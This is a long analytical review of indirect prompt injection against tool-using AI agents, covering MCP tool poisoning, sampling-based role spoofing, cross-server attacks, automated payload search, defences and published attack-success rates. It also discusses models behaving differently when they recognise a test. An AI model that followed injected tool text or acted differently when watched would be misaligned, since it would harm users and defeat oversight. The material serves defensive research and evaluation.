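MCP can change how often a given model follows an injection only by changing the text the model reads or the actions it can take. Sending the same email in a different message format changes neither. One experiment reports that attacks succeed twice as often through MCP as through direct function calls, but it doesn't show what differed in the models' input, and its totals are inconsistent. There is better evidence that success depends on the model and on software that limits which text gets through.

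### From the server to the model

If Lena's email reaches the assistant through an MCP mail server, the application first requests the server's list of tools. It adds each tool's name, description and schema to the model's input. The schema defines the tool's parameters and can include written explanations of them. When the model calls the email-reading tool, the application passes the call to the server and adds the returned email to the model's input, marked as tool text.

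Whether an application calls a mail function directly or through the Model Context Protocol, the model receives the function's description and parameters, and the email comes back under a tool marker. If the wording and formatting match, the model receives the same tokens.

Most of what MCP adds is for programs to read. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, every request in the current version carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. This information goes to the server, so it doesn't change how the model reads Lena's email. The Model Context Protocol schema also allows notes on content, such as its intended audience or priority, but these are optional hints for the application.

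Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, point out that MCP lets the application decide how much of a tool's description and output to show the model, and that applications usually include all of it. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, read the code of eleven agent frameworks, the libraries that connect models to tools. All eleven passed tool descriptions to the model without checking their content. When the researchers reported this to LangChain, its developers replied that the library is supposed to pass on the information exactly as it receives it.

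When a server returns structured data, the model's input can differ between applications. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) gives such data its own field and recommends repeating it as text for older applications. ClawHub's developer guide, *mcp best practices*, warns that Claude Code, Codex and Copilot drop the text if the two versions differ. If so, an injected instruction that appears only in the text would not reach the model in those applications.

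Servers can also declare an output schema, which their structured results must match. The current Model Context Protocol specification allows any JSON value as a structured result, whereas the previous revision required an object. A schema can require an email's date to be a valid date, but the body has to be free text, which can contain injected instructions.

The rules on trust don't solve this problem either. The June revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires applications to distrust a tool's annotations, such as a claim that it only reads data, unless they trust the server. The current specification also recommends keeping a human in the loop. But a trustworthy mail server will still deliver Lena's email with the outsider's request in it.

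### The same attacks with and without MCP

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, compared MCP with direct function calls on 847 attack cases. They adapted 312 cases from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, and wrote another 137 aimed at MCP itself. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Both conditions used tools with the same functions, the same payloads and the same prompting strategy, and the researchers even matched the network delay. These are the attack success rates:

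| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload in a resource, such as a file | 31.2% | 47.8% | +16.6 points |
| Payload in a tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | +23.7 points |
| One server's text triggers another's tools | 19.7% | 61.3% | +41.6 points |
| Server sends a prompt through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | +26.4 points |

The paper summarises this as an increase of 23–41%, a range that leaves out the smallest difference in the table. Elsewhere it gives an increase of 7 to 15 points for the same attack scenarios, but that comparison uses success rates published with the original benchmarks. The InjecAgent rates came from GPT-4, which Maloyan and Namiot didn't test.

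The overall rates are also inconsistent with the rest of the table. Any mix of the first three attack types that averages 26.4% with direct calls would average at least 53.4% with MCP. That is above the reported 52.8%, and including the sampling attacks should raise the average further. The totals could be consistent if the researchers counted sampling attacks as failures with direct calls, but those attacks couldn't run there. The paper doesn't give the number of cases of each type, so we can't recalculate the totals.

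MCP's sampling feature lets a server ask the application for a reply from the model. The server can write the prompt and label it as a user message, which moves an attacker's text out of the tool output and gives it the user's role marker. This is a real effect of the protocol. The models Syed and Yasaei tested complied more often with text in the user's message, so a high success rate is plausible. But there is no matching attack through an ordinary function call to compare with, so the 67.2% figure doesn't measure how much MCP amplifies an existing attack.

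The current Model Context Protocol specification lists sampling as deprecated, but the AI Alliance explains that deprecated features will keep working in every specification published within a year of this release.

The attacks across servers do have a baseline, which uses direct function calls, but it's hard to see why the difference is so large. Maloyan and Namiot argue that MCP doesn't isolate servers, so text from one can lead the model to use another's tools. Direct function calls don't normally isolate tools either. If the model can read Lena's email and use the file-sending tool, the email can prompt it to use that tool whether the two came from separate MCP servers or ordinary functions. The gap may be large because the direct-call version had fewer tools or kept them apart in some way.

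The researchers also found that attack success rose from 47.8% with one server to 78.3% with five, one of which the attacker controlled. They didn't test direct calls with the same growing set of tools, so the increase could come from the number of tools rather than the protocol.

A gap would probably remain without the 137 attacks aimed at MCP, because payloads in resources and tool responses also worked much better through MCP. The tool-response comparison is the most relevant here, and its gap of 23.7 points is unlikely to be chance unless that row contains very few cases. But even with the same tool function and payload, the model may not have seen the same input, because the MCP version might have formatted the output differently or described the tools in other words. Mou and colleagues found that format alone can matter, with attacks working better in free text than in JSON.

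A better test would save the model's complete input in each condition and compare the two token by token. If the inputs are identical, the model has the same probability of following the payload, and any difference in outcomes must come from the software that executes its calls. If they differ, the researchers could replay the direct-call run with one difference added at a time. Maloyan and Namiot don't report such a check, so their results don't establish that the protocol itself makes models more compliant.

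MCP could still make successful attacks more common in practice because it makes it easy to combine tools from several servers, including one that reads untrusted text and another that can send private data. This changes what a successful injection can do, even if the model is no more likely to follow the injected text. However, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool annotations argues that an agent with unrestricted command-line access is equally exposed whether the tool came through MCP or was built in.

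### Framework effects and model effects

Shaikh and Montaruli varied the framework and the model but used MCP throughout, so they didn't compare agents with and without it. They classify attacks into 25 kinds, which can enter through three fields that the attacker controls: a tool's description, the descriptions of its parameters, and its output. Their 45 test scenarios cover 23 of these kinds, and 26 of the scenarios target the tool description.

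Each agent had access to a malicious server and a legitimate one with tools for files and web requests. Most attacks tried to make the agent send the attacker a secret from a planted file. The researchers ran every scenario on 18 models, each with 11 frameworks and with the OpenAI API alone, for a total of 9,720 combinations. For the main results, they ran each combination once, in July 2026.

| Software around the model | ASR | Likely reason for the difference |
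|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | Rarely completes the outgoing call |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | Rejects tools with duplicate names |
| Eight other frameworks | 23.4% to 26.1% | – |
| OpenAI API, no framework | 25.3% | – |
| smolagents | 34.4% | Presents tools as Python code |

Adding one of the eight similar frameworks made almost no difference on average. But the API-only agent also took its tools from the MCP servers, so comparing against it measures the effect of adding a framework, not of using MCP.

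The three exceptions affected different stages of an attack. In 14 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, and Pydantic AI refused to load the tools, so the model never saw the injection. Leaving out those 250 runs raises Pydantic AI's attack success rate from 16.6% to 25.0%, in line with the other frameworks. With AG2, models still produced malicious calls, but the software seldom carried them out. Only smolagents clearly changed the text the model read, by presenting tools as Python code with their descriptions attached.

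The other frameworks had similar results partly because of the test design. LangChain, LlamaIndex and three others would normally fail or drop one tool when two have the same name. The researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version, so these frameworks may block some of these attacks in ordinary use.

The choice of model mattered far more. Attack success ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4% and DeepSeek V3.2 at 44.0%. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that resistance comes from the model, except for the accidental protection in Pydantic AI and AG2.

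A framework can still make a particular model easier or harder to attack without changing the average over all models much. Within a single model, the gap between the highest and lowest of the nine similar configurations had a median of 10.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 8 points for an average model, judging by a repeat of the whole experiment in which 93.5% of the verdicts stayed the same. But Llama 4 Maverick's gap was 36.5 points, too large to dismiss as noise.

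The overall success rate of 22.9% counts any malicious call the agent sent, as well as reads of the secret file. The secret reached the researchers' receiving server in only 255 runs, or 2.8% of those scored. The 2.8% figure understates how often agents tried to leak the secret, because many called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but never contacted the receiving server.

The attack types test the protocol less than their names suggest. Four scenarios refer to features such as streaming or notifications, but the text only contains a claim about the feature, and the software never used it to deliver the payload. All the servers also ran locally over the same connection type, so the experiment can't show whether the way messages travel affects how often injections succeed.

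### Agents that write code to use tools

Some newer MCP designs do change what the model reads. Instead of calling tools one at a time, the agent writes a program that calls them, and a separate environment runs it. Intermediate results stay in that environment, and only the final result enters the model's input. The main purpose is to save tokens and time, but the design can also reduce the model's exposure to injected instructions. If the user asks how many emails Lena sent this week, the program can count them and return a number without showing the model any of their text. But if the user wants a summary of her latest email, the program still has to return the text, including any instructions injected into it.

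With this design, an attacker who controls a tool can also put an instruction in a file name or an error message. The agent may look through file names to find its tools, and if the program fails, the model reads the error message before writing a new version.

Felendler and colleagues demonstrated four attacks on a database agent that used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. They report that two of the attacks worked on both the conventional design and the one that writes code. In one, the agent read a file while looking for tools, and an instruction in that file led it to reverse the condition in a database search. In the other, the agent followed an instruction in a tool description that made it break its own connection, and it kept trying without finishing the task.

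They list the other two attacks as working only on the code-writing design, but their reasons are less convincing. In the first, a malicious tool returned the wrong person's passkey, so the agent listed the wrong doors. The passkey was a false value rather than an instruction, and an agent that calls tools one at a time would presumably use it too. In the second, an error message told the agent to create an administrator account, and the agent's next program did so. The researchers argue that a conventional agent treats errors only as feedback. But conventional agents usually read error messages too, and one with the same account-creating tool could call it next.

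The demonstrations don't include success rates for attacks on either design, so they show possible routes but not which design is safer. The high success rate against smolagents, whose agents also write code, is a reason for concern. But smolagents differs from the other frameworks in several ways, so its test doesn't isolate the effect of writing code.

### Labelling text and limiting what gets through

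A protocol can label Lena's email as untrusted, or software can keep parts of the email from reaching the model. A label doesn't remove the injected instructions, so the model or the application still has to act on it. ClawHub lists an open proposal for MCP that would let a tool label its output as possibly containing untrusted content. An application could then block outgoing mail for the rest of the task. If it only passed the label to the model, the effect would depend on the model, as it does with the markers that spotlighting adds.

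Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol. It requires servers to prove their identity and sign their messages, labels prompts sent through sampling with their origin, and requires users to approve data moving between servers. In their tests, it lowered the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%.

The signatures probably don't account for much of the drop in ordinary injections. A signature on Lena's email would prove that the mail server sent it, but the signature would cover the outsider's request too. Asking the user for approval is a more likely explanation, and the reported rates assume that users check each approval request carefully. The paper also gives two different results for attacks across servers. Requiring approval alone left a success rate of 31.7%, with agents completing 87.4% of tasks. AttestMCP requires approval by default, but its reported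 rate is 8.7%, the same as for a complete ban on data moving between servers. Under the ban, agents completed only 61.8% of tasks.

Filtering tool descriptions is another option. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like patterns, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It flagged 6 of those 9 because they told the model to use a related tool instead. Descriptions have to contain some instructions, so malicious instructions are difficult to filter out by form alone.

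Tool outputs can be restricted more, because an agent often needs only a small part of them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method in which a language model is asked what data it expects from a tool call, in what format, and which values would make sense. After the tool returns its output, the model extracts only the matching data for the agent. If the user asks when Lena's meeting starts, the agent should receive a date and time but not the request for the budget file.

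For tasks that need longer text, they added a second check. It gives the output to a language model and watches whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the defence removes the part that seems to have triggered the call. They tested both parts on AgentDojo with three fixed types of attack:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, extraction | Tasks completed, both parts | ASR, no defence | ASR, extraction | ASR, both parts |
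|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 14.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack, and the attack success rates are averages over the three attacks. The paper's averages are a quarter lower because they also include the runs without an attack, where the success rate is zero.

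Extraction alone stopped most of the attacks that had worked, which supports the idea that limiting the text makes injections less likely to succeed. Adding the second check stopped nearly all the rest, but Qwen3-32B then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. The second check can mistake useful information for an injection. It would also work poorly when the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list, since legitimate items on the list should trigger tool calls.

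This restriction is weaker than a type check by ordinary software. A program that accepts only a date will reject a sentence, however persuasive it is. In this defence, a language model reads the whole output and decides what to extract, so a payload could be written to influence that model instead of the agent. The tests used only fixed attacks, so they don't show how well the extraction would resist an attacker who targeted it directly.

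As with the inflated refund, even a strict type check accepts a false value if it has the right type. Yu, Cheng and Liu acknowledge that their defence would miss an attack that replaced a doctor's email address with the attacker's to redirect the user's payment.

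## Do these effects hold for current models and for attackers who adapt?

The best closed models now resist nearly all fixed payloads, so most of the effects described above would be hard to measure on them using the original payloads. Attackers who revise their text still sometimes succeed, but often with different wording from what works on small open-weight models. Open-weight models, including some recent ones, remain much easier to attack, so the older findings may apply better to them.

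### Results in the latest system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report its safety test results. Anthropic and OpenAI both include results from Gray Swan on indirect injections. The usual figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, averaged over the scenarios.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test. Gray Swan runs a public tracker, and its results appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

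| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | – | – | 64.7% |
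| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight) | – | – | 94.3% |

Figures from different columns aren't directly comparable. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is listed at 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public competitions in early 2026. Those competitions ended months before Astra's release, so the benchmark measures how well Astra resists strong attacks that people wrote for other models. An attacker who could study Astra's replies might do better.

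The rates for single attempts are much lower, at 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5. This makes it very difficult to study wording on such models. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an experimenter would need about 12,000 trials per wording to detect a doubling of the success rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, compared with the 20 per wording in the experiments on GPT-4o-mini and Cursor.

OpenAI's internal tests use GPT-Red, an attacking model that learned through self-play (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold drop. The drop was only about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests score attacks differently, but a likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra had been trained on this kind of attack.

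Some of the resistance comes from software around the model. Anthropic describes classifiers that look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and change Claude's behaviour when they find an attack. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios, probably with safeguards on. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

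Where an agent encounters the payload still affects how often attacks succeed on fairly recent models. According to VentureBeat's summary of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the agent worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

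The LivePI benchmark shows a similar contrast. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists overall success rates between 10.7% and 29.6% for five models from spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists 100% for all five when the payload arrived in a group chat. With only 15 cases per model, a model's true rate could be below 80%, and the leaderboard doesn't show whether the group-chat cases also involved easier actions.

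Companies that sell protection against injections also publish benchmarks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* builds its attacks around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and claims to be the only known benchmark whose attacks have any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan contradicts this claim by reporting a 2.5% attack success rate against the same model.

### From one attempt to many

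An attacker can send Lena's assistant more than one email. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists 99% of injection attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the published results are lower than the formula predicts. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

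| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 100 scenarios have an average success rate of 1% per attempt, and each is attacked 100 times. If the rate is 1% in every scenario, at least one attack succeeds in about 63 of them. If the rate is 10% in ten scenarios and zero in the other 90, attacks succeed only in those ten. When success rates differ between scenarios, the overall rate after repeated attempts is always lower than the formula gives for the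 average.

An attacker gains less from repeating the same injection than from trying a new one, because a model that rejected an injection once will usually reject it again. In a deployed product, the provider may also notice the failed attempts and block the sender.

Learning can instead make the formula underestimate the risk, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so p rises over time. No row in the table exceeds the formula's prediction, but this doesn't show that learning is ineffective, since much of the Gray Swan benchmark consists of attacks written in advance.

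### Are more capable models easier to attack?

*MCPTox* and *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* both report that stronger models were more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions and using tools. MSB tested ten models on 2,000 attack cases with real MCP tools, and measured capability as the share of user tasks a model completed while under attack. The correlation between task completion and attack success, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.81. DeepSeek-V3.1 was highest on both, with 86.4% of tasks completed and 60.9% of attacks successful.

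This average covers 12 types of attack, and some of them hardly involve following an instruction. In the most successful type, a malicious tool has an extra parameter for information it doesn't need, such as the name of the model. Any agent that fills in the parameters as specified leaks that information, and GPT-5 did so in 98.75% of cases.

The results are quite different for the two attacks that put instructions in a malicious tool's output, one by imitating the user and the other through a false error message:

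| Model | User tasks completed | Imitated user | False error | Instruction in tool description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 35.1% | 19.0% | 4.9% |

Among the nine models other than GPT-5, the average success rate of these two output attacks has a correlation of about 0.87 with capability. Adding GPT-5 lowers the correlation to 0.40, because GPT-5 used tools very well but almost never obeyed these outputs. It was therefore already a large exception in 2025 to the benchmark's general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable. But GPT-5 did not resist other attacks as well. It followed nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions and 30% of those in documents retrieved by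 a harmless tool, though the 30% figure apparently comes from only about 20 cases.

Results on small open-weight models don't support the rule either. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in AgentDojo's banking environment, using four types of fixed attack in 576 scenarios. The attacks hijacked each model in 82% to 100% of cases. Among the Qwen3 models, the hijack rate fell with size, from 96% at 4 billion parameters to 91% at 8 billion and 82% at 14 billion. The three models that were hijacked every time completed only 25% to 31% of users' tasks.

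Among current flagships, more capable models aren't generally more vulnerable. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, Mythos Preview had the lowest attack success rate, at 5.9%, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview at resisting attacks on agents. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the ranking depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, Sol was the most robust.

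A model needs some skill to carry out an injected task, which explains why the weakest models in MSB and AgentDojo looked fairly safe. Once a model has that skill, training against injections probably matters more than capability. The open-weight models in Gray Swan's tracker fit this explanation, because their high attack success rates are unlikely to come from unusual skill with tools. The evidence is indirect because no developer has released two otherwise identical flagship models, one with such training and one without.

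### Attacks found by automated search

Hofer and colleagues tested what an attacker gains by searching for a payload instead of using a fixed one. They adapted two methods from jailbreak research and ran them on 80 pairs of a user task and an injected task from AgentDojo.

The GCG method needs access to the model's weights. It puts 15 tokens on each side of the attacker's demand and repeatedly swaps these tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The result usually looks like gibberish around a readable request. TAP needs only the agent's responses. One language model writes several payloads, another scores the agent's responses to them, and the most promising payloads go through further rounds of revision.

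They also ran both methods in a universal version, which looks for one wrapper that works around many different demands and user tasks. These are the attack success rates:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, one task at a time | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| GCG, one task at a time | 23.0% | under 1% (transferred) |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% (transferred) |

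A fixed plain instruction worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in the Slack environment, 20% in banking and almost never in the other two, or roughly 11% overall. Attacks found by searching with TAP succeeded about four times as often. The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from text optimised on open-weight models, because the attacker has no access to GPT-5's weights.

Gradients, the expected advantage of having a model's weights, didn't help much. In two of the environments, GCG succeeded about 33% of the time when it chose replacement tokens at random, compared with 25% when it used gradients. A stronger attacking model helped far more. Universal TAP succeeded against Qwen3-4B 45.2% of the time with GPT-5 as the attacker, but only 10.7% with GPT-5-mini. Against GPT-5, the rates were 4.7% and 0.4%. A low success rate under automated attack may therefore only mean that the attacker was weak.

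The average success rate also doesn't show how many task pairs an attack can break. On GPT-5, the two versions of TAP have nearly the same average, but universal TAP broke 30% of the task pairs at least once over four searches, while the version that handles one task at a time broke about 14%. An attacker with many possible targets would prefer the universal version, but one who needs a reliable attack on a known weak point might not.

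Payloads transferred well between tasks but poorly between developers. Universal TAP worked nearly as well on Qwen3-4B in the travel environment, which the search had never used, as in the others. On GPT-5 its success rate there was zero. For transfer between models, the researchers took GCG payloads that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged:

| Target | GCG, one task at a time | GCG, universal |
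|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

These results cover only gibberish payloads. Readable ones may transfer better, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's revised emails did between several closed models. But human-written attacks may face a similar barrier. Hofer and colleagues report that 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model in Dziemian and colleagues' public competition failed on every closed model. Capability and robustness were also only weakly related across model families in that competition.

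Anthropic claims, in its account of its browser defences, that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used both human and automated attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Hofer and colleagues report that the adaptive attacks in that paper got past 12 published defences with success rates above 90%. Some of those attacks were jailbreaks rather than injections.

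These results are harder to compare with those for the fixed attacks in Zhu and colleagues' test, which reportedly hijacked Qwen3-4B in 96% of banking scenarios. Hofer and colleagues' plain instruction worked about 20% of the time on the same model in the same environment, and even their search averaged only 45% across environments. Different wordings could explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the two groups also built or scored the test differently. Zhu and colleagues modified the standard AgentDojo set-up.

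Their conclusions about defences also need care. They report that repeating the user's request after the tool output made Qwen3-14B slightly easier to hijack, but the difference was 1 percentage point, or about six of 576 scenarios, and could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that this defence didn't noticeably help, although a similar one had reduced attacks through tool outputs in the channel experiment.

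### Why a ranking can change under search

A factor experiment usually holds the text fixed, but an attacker who searches doesn't. Let s(c, w) be the success rate of wording w in channel c. An experiment with one wording, w₀, compares s(c₁, w₀) with s(c₂, w₀). The attacker's best result in each channel is

S(c) = maxᵤᵥ s(c, w), with the maximum taken over every wording w that the attacker can find

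The order of the channels can be different under the two measures. These invented rates are for Lena's attacker, who can place the request for the budget file in an email or a calendar entry:

| | Announced override | Urgent notice | Looks like part of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| Calendar entry | 2% | 3% | 30% |

An experiment that used only the override would make email look five times as risky as the calendar. But the calendar is riskier against an attacker who tries every option, who succeeds 30% of the time there and 12% through email. If the developer then trains the assistant to ignore the best calendar wording, the attacker switches to email and still succeeds 12% of the time. A defence against the attacker's best option therefore lowers the success rate only to that of the next best one.

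Hofer and colleagues saw such a shift in wording. On Qwen3-4B, TAP often succeeded on the first try with text that claimed authority and told the agent to abandon its task. Such text mostly failed on GPT-5, where successful payloads looked like normal content for the document, such as payment details on a bill, or presented the injected action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details, which stopped attacks that needed it to act without the user's input.

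They didn't count how often each style worked, so this is an observation rather than a measured ranking. It agrees with the earlier finding that agents tend to comply when an action looks like a required part of their job. It also fits the memory experiment, where the GPT models rarely acted on the invented review but nearly always acted on the payload found by search.

The most effective wording for injected instructions will probably keep changing. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warned in iAfrica's report that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for real instructions. Developers can train models against that style too once they have examples.

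Factor experiments can still be useful against attackers who adapt. A low success rate for a channel after equally thorough searches for attacks in every channel is much better evidence of safety than a low rate for one template. Researchers have to give each condition the same search budget and then test the winning payloads on fresh runs, because the best of many noisy results will look better than it is. Hofer and colleagues ran each final payload six more times for this reason, but they compared search methods and models, not channels or document types.

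### Does the model recognise the test?

Test environments contain many artificial details, such as invented companies, tiny mailboxes and odd account numbers. A model that recognises the test might refuse an injection it would follow in real use, because the test obviously rewards refusal. The measured attack success rate would then be too low. The model might also follow an injection it would otherwise refuse, because nothing real is at stake, which would make the measured rate too high.

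If Lena's assistant ignores the budget request because it looks like a typical injection, the test result is valid, since the assistant would presumably ignore a real injection for the same reason. The result is invalid only if the assistant's behaviour depends on signs that the mailbox itself is fake.

There is little measured evidence on whether models recognize injection tests as tests. OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its alignment tests for Astra, and counts cases where the model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded. This count misses cases where the model recognizes a test without writing so. None of the injection results described here includes a similar count.

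In one of Hofer and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 remarked that the attacker's artificial account number didn't look standard and asked for confirmation, but it still used the attacker's payment details in its work. It may have suspected a typing error rather than a test, so the example doesn't show whether recognizing a test affects compliance.

A direct experiment would put identical payloads in two versions of the same environment, one with obviously fake names and numbers and one with realistic ones. If compliance differed, researchers would still have to check whether the realistic details had just made the request more believable. They could add the same details to harmless requests and see whether the agent became more willing to carry those out too.

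Test recognition could also distort comparisons between wordings. Crude override phrases are common in public benchmarks, so models may recognize them as tests more often than they do a plausible note about a missing approval. Part of the measured advantage of subtle wordings on recent models could come from this difference in recognition.
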